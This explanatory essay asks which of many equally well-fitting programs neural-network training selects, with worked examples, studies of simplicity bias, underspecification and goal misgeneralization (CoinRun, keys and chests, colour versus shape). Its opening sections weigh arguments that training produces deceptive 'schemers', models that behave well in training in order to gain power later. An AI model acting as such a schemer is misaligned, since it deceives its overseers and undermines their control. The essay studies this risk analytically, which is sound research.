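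Another commenter noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would hold for any other property. The proof also doesn't need π to learn, only to be deceptive on at least one task. The result therefore transfers deception from a set of tasks to a single task, but it doesn't show that any smallest circuit is deceptive in the first place. The author agreed that the proof was more general than the post had made it look. The case against a speed bias depends on the post's story about learning, which the author said was there to make the starting assumption plausible.

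In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith roughly estimated the trade-off between speed and simplicity for a hypothetical network with a trillion parameters that can take fewer than 10,000 sequential steps per input. If a deceptive system needs at least ten steps to conclude that it should behave well for now, it uses about 0.1% of its computation on this. Its advantage is a simpler goal. But a capable model already has concepts such as honesty, and Carlsmith estimated that representing or pointing to one would take at most a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%. He concluded that the loss of speed probably outweighs the gain in simplicity.

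These percentages measure different resources. Carlsmith's conclusion would reverse if training favoured saving a given percentage of parameters more than a thousand times as strongly as saving the same percentage of computation. He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy" and thinks that other influences, such as how early the developers stop training, could easily outweigh both effects. He also leaves open how much of the disadvantage of slower computation would come from lower reward and how much from a separate bias in training towards speed.

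### What counting arguments count

*counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, gives the general form of another argument about which goal a system will have. The argument is that if there are many more Xs than Ys in the space we are drawing from, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X.

Carlsmith applied this to "schemers", his term for models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. More schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well, so we should expect training to produce one. He put more trust in a weaker, "hazy" version of the argument, that there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer and the possibility therefore deserves substantial weight. He saw this mainly as a reason to be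 agnostic about what training favours.

Belrose and Pope replied with a parody. They argued that training should almost always produce a network that fails on new examples, because only rather specific functions generalize beyond the training data, while a function that merely fits the data may do anything elsewhere. They considered a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions answer every training example correctly. Nearly all of these functions get nearly all the other sums wrong, but the trained network generalized to new sums.

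Belrose and Pope cite an experiment that deliberately found networks with near-perfect training accuracy but test accuracy no better than chance. The architecture could therefore express functions that generalize badly, so limits on what it can express don't explain why ordinary training avoided them.

They traced the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we know of no reason to favour one. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we apply the principle to the six faces of a die, each has a probability of 1/6, but if we apply it to all the orientations in which the die could land, we should expect the die to end up balanced on a corner often.

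Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, answered that one should count the programs or parameter settings that implement functions, rather than the functions themselves, as the parody does. Suppose every program has N bits and a function needs only k of them. The remaining N − k bits can take any value, so 2^(N−k) programs implement that function. A function that needs 10 fewer bits therefore has 1,024 times as many programs, which matches the odds under the simplicity prior. Counted this way, the programs that generalize can easily outnumber those that memorize.

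A small invented example shows how much the unit of counting matters. A network has 20 parameters, each of which is 0 or 1. After training, it will meet three new situations with two options each, so there are eight possible patterns of behaviour, one of which is intended. Besides the intended goal, 100 proxy goals fit the training data, and they lead to the other seven patterns. The intended pattern requires four parameters to have particular values, and each of the others requires ten.

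| What we count | Intended | All that fit the training data | Intended share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 1 | 101 | 1% |
| Functions (patterns of behaviour) | 1 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Parameter settings | 65,536 | 72,704 | 90% |

Counting parameter settings doesn't always favour the intended goal. If one of the other patterns required only two particular values instead of ten, 262,144 settings would produce it, and the intended goal's share would fall to about 20%. Training may also reach some settings more easily than others, so the share of settings is only a guide to what training will produce. Hubinger was happy in principle to count over the parameters of real networks, but he didn't think anyone understood them well enough to do it.

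Another problem with counting goals is that it assumes goals are separate things inside a system. Belrose and Pope think a goal is only a way of summarizing behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. Since the black dots in its pond are usually flies, natural selection can't distinguish a frog that aims at flies from one that aims at black dots. They answer that selection only needs to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That may be enough for a frog in its pond, but we still don't know what the frog will do with a black dot that isn't a fly. Even if we don't talk about inner goals, two programs can still respond differently to such a dot.

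In the comments on the essay, one defender of the counting argument combined it with a simplicity bias. "The goal is" makes a shorter program than "the goal is helpfulness". If the shorter program takes its goal from the random bits that follow, a simplicity bias would favour it, and most of the goals it could get this way would be bad. Such a program would have to reason its way to good behaviour in training. The commenter agreed that CoinRun agents were far from capable of such reasoning, and that without this ability counting arguments provide very little evidence of danger.

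Another commenter asked what counting adds once we have weighted everything by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, nearly all the possible values for its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. This reasoning works for the coin because every toss is evidence about its bias. Training provides no evidence that distinguishes two programs that act alike throughout it, so only the weighting can separate them.

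### Whether most generalizations fail under any bias

Some people think the details of the bias hardly matter. They argue that if many proxies fit a complex training set but fail off-distribution, the learner will probably end up with one of them unless its bias is unusually benign. One participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay maintained that this holds under every reasonable account of neural networks' inductive bias.

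The claim can't hold for every possible bias. For any program that fits the training data, some prior gives it a probability of 99% among the programs that fit equally well, and further data of the same kind won't change that probability. The claim must therefore be about most biases, or most reasonable ones. "Most" requires a way of weighting biases against each other, which leads back to Sterkenburg and Grünwald's reply to Wolpert. Making an exception for benign biases also means accepting that the bias matters.

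The large number of ways to fail also doesn't make failure likely by itself. Suppose a system will face 20 new situations with two options each. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible patterns of choices is right every time. If a bias makes the right choice 90% likely in each situation, and the choices are independent, the system has only a 12% chance of getting all 20 right. But if the bias selects a single rule for all 20 situations, with a 90% chance that it is "go to the coin" and a 10% chance that it is "go right", the chance of getting all 20 right is 90%. A CoinRun agent that has learned to go right applies that one rule in every level, so its choices are not independent. The same dependence means that if the learner picks the wrong rule, the system may fail in all 20 situations.

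One sceptic in the discussion offered CoinRun as evidence against the claim. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of training levels, the agent learned to fetch it. Countless strange policies would also have fitted the mixed levels, but the agent learned none of them. This is good evidence that the learner's bias isn't arbitrary. However, the mixed levels made misplaced coins part of the training distribution, so the result doesn't show what happens when the designers fail to think of the distinguishing environment.

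The claim is much easier to defend when it is about a particular learner and a particular goal. Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits more to describe than the simplest proxy, in the description language implied by the learner's bias. Then the prior odds are about a billion to one in favour of the proxy, and no amount of ordinary training data will change them. Five observations from environments that distinguish the two, each favouring the intended goal by 99 to 1, would be enough to put it ahead of that proxy.

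## What neural-network training favours

Developers shape a neural network's inductive bias through several choices rather than by writing down a prior. They choose an architecture, starting values for the parameters, a scale for the inputs, an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) and an order for the data. Together with the training data, these choices determine which of many equally good programs the network learns. In a model with only two weights, we can work out by hand what each choice does.

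### Two features that always agree

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are input features and w₁ and w₂ are learned weights. In every training example, both features equal the target y. The prediction is then (w₁ + w₂)y, so any two weights that add up to 1 give zero training error.

Gradient descent on squared error changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's feature. Because the two features are equal in the training data, both weights change by the same amount. If they start at (0, 0), they rise together and stop at (0.5, 0.5). If they start at (1, 0), the error is already zero and they stay there. On the input (1, −1), where the features differ, the first model predicts 0 and the second predicts 1. The prediction on this input is w₁ − w₂, which training does not change.

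Of all the weights that fit the data, (0.5, 0.5) has the smallest sum of squares. In general, gradient descent on a linear model with squared error, starting from zero, reaches the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Researchers call this an *implicit bias* of gradient descent because nothing in the training objective rewards small weights.

If the second feature is instead three times as large, so that x₂ = 3y, its weight changes three times as fast as the first weight, and descent from zero stops at (0.1, 0.3). The second feature then supplies nine tenths of the prediction. On the input (1, −3), the model predicts 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so it mostly follows the second feature, only because of the units used to record that feature.

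The optimizer can partly undo this. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's steps by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so the factor of 3 cancels. Both weights rise equally and stop at (0.25, 0.25).

Changing the architecture can have the opposite effect. Suppose each weight is the product of two parameters, as in a simple two-layer network. Each weight then grows in proportion to both its current size and its feature, so the second weight's lead compounds. If both weights start at 0.001 and the steps are small, the second feature ends up supplying more than 99% of the prediction.

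| Set-up | Final weights | Prediction when the features disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Equal features, start at (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| Equal features, start at (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Second feature three times as large, start at (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.8 |
| The same, with Adam | (0.25, 0.25) | −0.5 |
| Second feature three times as large, two parameters per weight | (0.007, 0.331) | −0.99 |

Training error is zero in every row. If the intended rule is "follow the first feature", the correct answer in the last column is always 1, and only the model that started with the right weights outputs 1.

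The order of the data matters too. Suppose some examples have x₂ = 0, so that only the first feature predicts the target. A model that starts from zero and trains on these first reaches the weights (1, 0), and later examples with equal features don't change them. In the opposite order it ends at (1, 0.5), which no longer fits the examples it trained on first.

In larger networks, the starting values don't always matter this much. When Teney and colleagues wanted several image models that relied on different features of the same data, different random starts often weren't enough, so they had to add a penalty that forced the models to differ. But they also cite an earlier study in which the random seed alone made a large difference to performance on unfamiliar data. How much the seed matters therefore seems to vary from task to task.

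### Sampling networks at random

For very small networks, researchers can set the parameters at random many times and count how often each function results. Hubinger recommended this kind of count in the debate about counting arguments.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Each function from inputs to output can be written as a list of 128 outputs, one for each possible input combination, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. The network could express almost all of them. The researchers sampled up to 10 billion random parameter settings and recorded the function each one produced.

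Some functions came up far more often than others. The r-th most common function had a probability of approximately 1/(128 · ln 2 · r). Under this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of all draws. If every function were equally likely, its share would be about 3 × 10^−39.

To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues applied Lempel-Ziv compression, which looks for repeated patterns, to each function's list of 128 answers. All the frequent functions had low complexity. This agreed with an upper bound from information theory,

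P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the estimated complexity of the function f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound doesn't show that any given network is biased, only what form a bias would take if there is one. The evidence for the bias itself comes from the sampling. Other measures of complexity gave similar results, and a larger network that labelled 1,000 photographs showed the same pattern.

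Developers train networks rather than sampling their parameters at random, so Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that training picks roughly at random among the parameter settings that fit the data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on small batches of examples.) They trained the same network between 10,000 and a million times from different random starts, stopping each run when the network made no errors on the training data, and counted how often each pattern of test answers appeared. They then estimated how often each pattern would appear among randomly sampled networks that fit the training data. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for several architectures, optimizers and datasets. They concluded that the bias comes mainly from how parameters map to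 functions, and that the optimizer, batch size and learning rate have smaller, "second order" effects.

These second-order effects could determine which proxy a system learns. The sampling probabilities in the study spanned hundreds of orders of magnitude, so a tenfold difference between training and sampling hardly affects the overall agreement. But if sampling favours "go to the coin" over "go right" by three to one, a tenfold difference is enough to reverse the preference. The study compared functions on ordinary test examples from the same datasets, so it doesn't establish that training and sampling would agree off-distribution.

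Another weakness of this early work was that nobody could vary the simplicity bias much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to vary it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. A network applies an *activation function* to each internal value between its layers. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves the others unchanged. With tanh, an S-shaped function, the simplicity bias weakens as the random starting weights get larger. They compared tanh networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 with others where it was 8, training both on 64 of the 128 inputs and testing them on the other 64.

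On simple targets, the networks with large weights made many more mistakes than those with small weights. They usually learned a function more complex than the target, whereas the networks with small weights usually learned one simpler than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets. Larger weights also made networks worse at classifying images of handwritten digits and everyday objects.

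A bias towards simplicity has to be very strong to have this effect, because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the small-weight networks, the probability of each such function shrinks roughly as 2^−K, so every level of complexity gets a similar total probability. If the probability shrank only as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 20. In the large-weight networks, the bias was too weak even though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function.

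Mingard and colleagues offer this to explain why large networks generalize at all. They say that optimization may add useful biases of its own, and that these probably account for much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4.

### Functions of minimum degree

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) can often predict exactly which function a network will learn, whereas sampling shows only a general tendency. The network's inputs are bits, each with the value 1 or −1. Any function of these bits can be written as a weighted sum of products of bits, and the degree of each product is the number of bits in it.

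Suppose the target is x₁x₃, but x₃ equals 1 in every training example. Then x₁ and x₁x₃ agree on the training data but have opposite signs when x₃ = −1. Abbe and colleagues predict that the network will learn x₁, because it has the lower degree. In general, they predict that it will learn the *minimum-degree interpolator*. To find this function, we start with all the functions that fit the training data and keep those with the least squared weight on products of the highest degree. We then repeat this with the remaining functions for each lower degree in turn, until only one is left.

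The proof covers *random features* models, which have a fixed, random first layer and learn only the weights of the last. Such a model is linear in the weights it learns, so gradient descent from zero again finds the fit whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. High-degree products are only weakly present in the random features, so the model needs large weights to express them. These products are therefore at the same disadvantage as the smaller feature in the two-feature example.

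A model with 15 input bits, infinitely many random features and the activation function (1 + z)² learns exactly (16/17)x₁ + (1/17)x₁x₃. When x₃ changes to −1, it predicts about 0.88x₁, which has the wrong sign if the intended function was x₁x₃. With d input bits, the coefficient of x₁x₃ is 1/(d + 2), which shrinks towards zero as d grows.

Abbe and colleagues then trained several kinds of network on 15-bit inputs. Transformers, the architecture behind modern language models, learned functions very close to the minimum-degree interpolator. (These transformers could attend to the whole input at once, whereas most language models can attend only to the current and earlier positions.) Ordinary multi-layer networks showed a weaker form of the same bias, leaving some weight on the higher-degree product. High learning rates increased this remaining weight, which Abbe and colleagues call "leakage".

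A minimum-degree function isn't always simple in other ways. If the target is x₁x₂ and the training data never include the input (−1, −1), the minimum-degree interpolator is x₁ + x₂ − 1. It predicts −3 on the missing input, although the target only takes the values 1 and −1. In another experiment, the minimum-degree interpolator replaced a single product with seven terms and lost the symmetry of the original function. A learner that preferred short formulas might have kept the original. So "simplicity bias" can refer to different preferences that lead to different behaviour outside the training distribution.

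The minimum-degree bias makes it hard to learn how a target function depends on inputs that stay constant in training. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) contains a short proof. If a function fits the training data but depends on an input that was always 1, replacing that input with the constant 1 gives a function that fits the data equally well and has a lower degree profile. The minimum-degree interpolator therefore does not depend on any such input, and it fails to match the target whenever the target does.

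Abbe and colleagues also used the bias to show that the order of the data can determine whether a network learns a function. They trained a network to multiply 30 bits, each either 1 or −1. It failed when the examples were in random order, even with 100,000 of them. The same network succeeded when it saw examples with few −1s first and examples with more later, because it could then build up the product from simpler functions.

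### How architecture changes the bias

The minimum-degree bias can disappear after a small change of architecture. Abbe and colleagues removed their transformer's information about position and allowed each position to attend only to itself and earlier ones. They trained it on the product of two out of 16 bits, with one of the two fixed at 1. When the product was of the first two bits and the first was fixed, the higher-degree term, the product itself, had an average weight of 0.55. When the second was fixed, the weight was about −0.02. In the first case, the unfixed bit alone had a weight of 0.45, so the two terms almost cancel when the fixed bit flips, and the network predicts close to zero, matching neither the product nor the unfixed bit. Restoring the information about position reduced the 0.55 weight to 0.17.

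In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) argue that the simplicity bias of common architectures comes from particular components and is not inherent to neural networks. They gave random weights to many kinds of untrained network and measured the complexity of the resulting functions in three ways: how rapidly a function's output varies as the input changes, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and how well its outputs compress.

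ReLU networks almost always produced simple functions, however large their weights and however many layers they had. Networks with tanh or sine as the activation function produced much more complex functions as their weights grew or layers were added. Two common components, layer normalization (which rescales the values inside the network) and residual connections (which let information bypass a layer), lowered complexity. Multiplying internal values together, as a transformer's attention layers do, raised it. Adding more units to each layer made no difference.

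*Neural Redshift* also shows that these differences affect trained networks. In one task, networks had to decide whether the sum of several whole numbers, when divided by 10, 7 or 4, left a remainder in the lower part of its range. A smaller divisor makes the answer alternate more rapidly as the sum increases. ReLU networks could fit the training data in all three versions, but were reliable on new examples only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after Teney and colleagues tuned a constant that multiplies the input to each activation function.

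In another experiment, this constant determined which of two rules a network learned. Each training image showed a handwritten digit next to a band of colour, and both the digit and the colour's intensity predicted the label. In networks with activation functions such as tanh, a small constant led to reliance on the colour, the simpler feature. A medium constant made the networks much better at using the digit, but a larger one made them worse again. The data and the training objective were the same throughout.

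This result is good evidence that developers can change which rule a network learns, among several that fit the training data equally well, without changing the performance measure. But they have to know in advance that they want the more complex rule, and even then matching complexity may not be enough. Some activation functions failed on the remainder task however carefully Teney and colleagues tuned the constant.

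In another experiment, some networks started with weights that produced a complex function. If the architecture favoured simplicity, training still led to a simple function, so an architecture's bias can apparently override unusual starting weights. In the two-feature model, by contrast, the starting weights alone determine the outcome.

Most of these networks were small. To check transformers, Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from untrained copies of the language model GPT-2. The sequences were fairly repetitive and compressible. Replacing the model's activation function with ReLU made them even simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex. This suggests that language models start out with a similar bias, but it doesn't show how much of that bias survives training on large amounts of text.

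More recent work asks which tasks a simplicity bias helps. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated search for the best activation function for each task. For image classification, the search found functions almost identical to ReLU and its close relatives. For several other tasks, it found functions that biased networks towards greater complexity and outperformed ReLU. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) distinguishes between types of image task, because the role of simplicity bias differs among them too.

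An experiment can also mislead if it compares too few rules. An earlier study had found that transformers prefer rules based on hierarchical structure. *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Wilson and Frank, 2023) considered a wider range of possible rules and found no such preference; the transformers preferred a strategy based on counting.

### When the more visible feature wins

In the two-feature example, the two rules are equally simple, and the size of a feature determines how much the model relies on it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) studies this effect in larger networks. It distinguishes a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the right label) from its *availability* (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

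One study trained networks on datasets with two features, a "core" feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a "shortcut" that was never more predictive. The study amplified the shortcut and compared each network's reliance on it with that of a statistically optimal classifier. When the two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. For instance, networks relied too heavily on a shortcut that was right 85% of the time if it was 64 times as strong as the core feature.

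Linear models had little of this bias. The features in these datasets sometimes disagreed, and the disagreements determined a single best weighting. If we triple the size of a feature, a linear model can compensate by using a third of the weight. The two-feature example was different because its features agreed on every training example, so the data left the weights undetermined. A single hidden layer with ReLU or tanh was enough to bring the bias back, and Hermann and colleagues proved a version of this contrast for simplified two-layer networks.

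Adding layers made ReLU networks rely on the shortcut even more. In *Neural Redshift*, though, extra layers hardly affected the complexity of random ReLU networks. The set-ups differ, but the contrast suggests that the complexity of random networks isn't enough to predict which features a trained network will use.

Hermann and colleagues also tested a standard image network, ResNet-18, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. Using the circle's colour is as simple a rule as using the square's, but the network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was the less reliable guide. They suggest that this may be why image classifiers often rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more of a picture than the object does.

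The scale of an input can also outweigh the simplicity of a rule. In the random features model with 15 bits, recording x₃ as 4 or −4 instead of 1 or −1 does not change the training labels or the two rules, but it gives x₁ and x₁x₃ equal weights of 0.5. If we record x₃ as 8 or −8, the higher-degree product gets 80% of the weight. When x₃ becomes negative, the model then predicts −0.6x₁, compared with 0.88x₁ under the original encoding.

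### Simple functions and simple goals

All of these studies measure the complexity of functions from inputs to outputs. Many arguments about goal misgeneralization instead concern the complexity of goals, and a simpler goal can require a more complex function. In chess, "deliver checkmate" is a very simple goal, but achieving it reliably takes an extremely complex function. "Make the most valuable capture available" is a more complex goal because it requires a table of what each piece is worth, but the function needed is much simpler because it involves searching only one move ahead.

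Suppose, using invented numbers, that a procedure for searching many moves ahead takes 5,000 bits to describe, the definition of checkmate 50, the table of piece values 100 and the rule for making captures 500. A program that searches for checkmate then needs 5,050 bits, while one that just makes captures needs 600. If both win all their training games because the opponents are weak, a simplicity bias strongly favours the second.

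But if the network already contains the search procedure, perhaps because other tasks require it, searching for checkmate takes only 50 more bits. Searching for ways to win material takes 100 more, and making captures without searching takes 600, so the bias now favours checkmate. A simplicity bias over functions therefore favours simple goals only if the goal is a separate part of the program that the rest can use without modification. Belrose and Pope's objection to counting goals implies that a given network may not be organised this way. The sampling experiments can't settle whether it is, since their networks only label inputs, which doesn't require planning.

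Even if training did favour simple goals, these might not be the intended ones. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that engineers have struggled with for decades. If a very small network does well on such a problem, it has probably learned a superficial feature that happens to work in the training data. The paper therefore proposes using small networks to detect shortcuts, so that a larger network can learn to avoid them.

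CoinRun can't show whether training favours simple functions or simple goals, because going right is simpler both as a function and as a goal. A test would need a proxy goal that is easy to state but hard to pursue, and an intended goal for which the opposite is true.

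## Experiments in which equal training scores gave different behaviour

To find programs with equal training scores, researchers can train the same network many times and change only the *random seed*, a number that determines random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the copies score equally well on data like the training data but act differently on unfamiliar data, the training score can't explain the difference.

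In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for this kind of underspecification in models from several fields. One example is a standard epidemic model, which is simple enough to show why different parameter values can fit the same data equally well. Each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate this difference, but not β or D separately.

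In an epidemic model where each early patient infects β people per day for an average of D days, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give an initial growth rate of 0.2 per day. In the first case, each early patient infects three people on average, and about 30% of the population has the disease at the peak. In the second, each early patient infects 1.2 people on average, and the peak is about 1.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data by gradient descent, the starting guess for D determined the forecast.

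A model can also fail on new data because the wrong rule gets the best training score. D'Amour and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so the best-scoring program would use them, and every retrained copy should have the same fault. Faults that vary between copies need a different explanation.

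### Image classifiers that differ only in their seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies averaged about 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Both test sets had the same number of photographs, so a smaller test set can't explain the wider spread. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs also poorly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones.

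The seed mattered much less for some changes to the photographs than for others. When the researchers altered the brightness, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. They also tested 30 copies of a larger classifier that had first trained on a much bigger collection of images. These copies varied less on pixelated photographs (0.8 points) but more on low-contrast ones (1.9 points, against 0.8 for ResNet-50). But the ResNet-50 copies had little room to vary on low-contrast photographs because they got only 9% of them right.

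Even when copies have similar accuracy on unfamiliar data, they may make different mistakes. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points. Yet two copies gave different answers for 51% of the photographs on average, compared with about 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some increase is unsurprising, since the copies got only 26% of ObjectNet right and two copies that are both wrong can give different wrong answers.

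In the second domain, medical imaging, D'Amour and colleagues took ten copies of a model that detects eye disease caused by diabetes and tested them on photographs from a type of camera not used in training. Performance varied more between copies on these photographs than on the standard test set. The new set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard one, but the difference in variation was unlikely to be due to chance even after a statistical test allowed for this (p = 0.007).

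They then compared two of the copies in more detail. The copies' calibration, meaning how closely their stated probabilities of disease matched the actual frequencies, was almost the same on the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one. A clinic with the new camera could get different risk estimates for the same patient depending on which copy it installed, although the standard test gave no reason to prefer either. This study is smaller than the ImageNet one, but the model was designed for real use.

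### A hundred language models and a rule about shared words

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, used a test that reveals which rule a classifier has learned, which accuracy on corrupted photographs does not. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer language model, to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

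On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. A second test used sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", although the second sentence uses only words from the first. A model that assumes shared words mean implication could do well in training but would get this pair wrong.

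When the two sentences swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would score 50%, so a copy that scores 0% is consistently applying the wrong rule. Across all the pairs designed to make the shared-words rule fail, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

The copies' results were fairly consistent in the other five categories of the test, and even the best copies did only slightly better than chance on the pairs where the shared-words rule gives the wrong answer. All of them favoured the shortcut, to a degree that depended on the seed.

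The training scores were probably only nearly equal, because sentences from the same source as the training data occasionally break the shared-words rule. One sentence pair in the standard test swaps the names of two animals, and all 100 copies got it wrong. Such pairs seem to have been too rare to train the rule out of the copies.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many parameter settings that fit the data about equally well, and that a stronger inductive bias might make the results more consistent. Later work supports the first suggestion. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a study of the same 100 models, which found that models relying on shared words and models using sentence structure lie in separate "basins", regions of parameter settings with low training error surrounded by settings with higher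 error. Once gradient descent settles in one basin, more training on the same data is unlikely to move it to another.

The effect of the seed also depends on the architecture. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 100 copies of each of six types of network were trained on data that fitted two rules equally well. For some types, every copy followed the same rule, while other types had copies that were strongly biased towards opposite rules.

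Developers can't solve the problem by choosing the run with the best standard score. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT on another language task. The 15% of runs with the highest scores on one set of examples beat the average by only 0.09% on a second set from the same distribution, so most of the differences between the runs' scores were noise. Runs of the larger version of BERT differed more in true accuracy. A validation score would help weed out the bad ones, but it still wouldn't detect a rule that works on all the familiar examples but fails on others.

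D'Amour and colleagues found that the pretraining seed matters too. They pretrained five copies of the larger BERT and fine-tuned each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 models were about equally accurate, but differed in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

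### The coin, the wall and the keys

Reinforcement learning makes it easier to ask which goal a system pursues, because the system has to act. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. They counted it as goal misgeneralization when an agent missed the coin but still reached the end of the level.

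An agent can also collect a coin by accident because the coin lies in its path. To estimate how often this happens, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Even agents that had never encountered a misplaced coin in training missed a visible coin somewhat less often than an invisible one, so the coin may have had a small influence on them.

Misplacing the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure rate, and misplacing it in more levels reduced the rate further. With 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000, far more than the 16 clear observations that would overturn a 100-bit gap in a prior. The experiment therefore shows that training can overcome the preference for going right, but not how strong that preference was.

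Unlike the BERT models, the CoinRun agents behaved consistently across random seeds. The training score can't explain their consistent fault, because an agent that went to the coin would have earned the same reward. With the ink marks, by contrast, a consistent fault was a sign that the wrong rule scored higher in training. A bias shared by all the agents can produce a consistent fault even when the right and wrong rules score equally.

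The agents might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level rather than to go right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. The network also had a "critic", a part that estimates future reward and helps to train the part that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts had therefore learned different proxies, although they were trained on the same levels.

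In another of their games, agents collected keys and used them to open chests. They earned a reward only for opening a chest. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so agents could do well by collecting every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier goal to learn because agents came across them more often than they earned rewards.

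### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the line blocked the way. This looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to investigate this preference. They noticed that the game shrinks its images before passing them to the network, which made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. The original choice was therefore not a fair test of colour against shape, so they built a simpler maze with clearly visible objects in pure colours.

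Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the seed, and tested each one on 1,000 new levels. The seed determined both the training mazes and the starting weights, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Agents heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

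Given a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others continued to prefer the gem. Almost all the agents remained good at navigating the maze.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to how computers represent colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow has high values in the red and green grids. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one, and both methods work equally well in training. A green line hardly shows up in the red grid, so an agent that uses the red grid goes to the yellow gem. An agent that uses the green grid can detect both objects, and presumably chooses the line because its shape is familiar.

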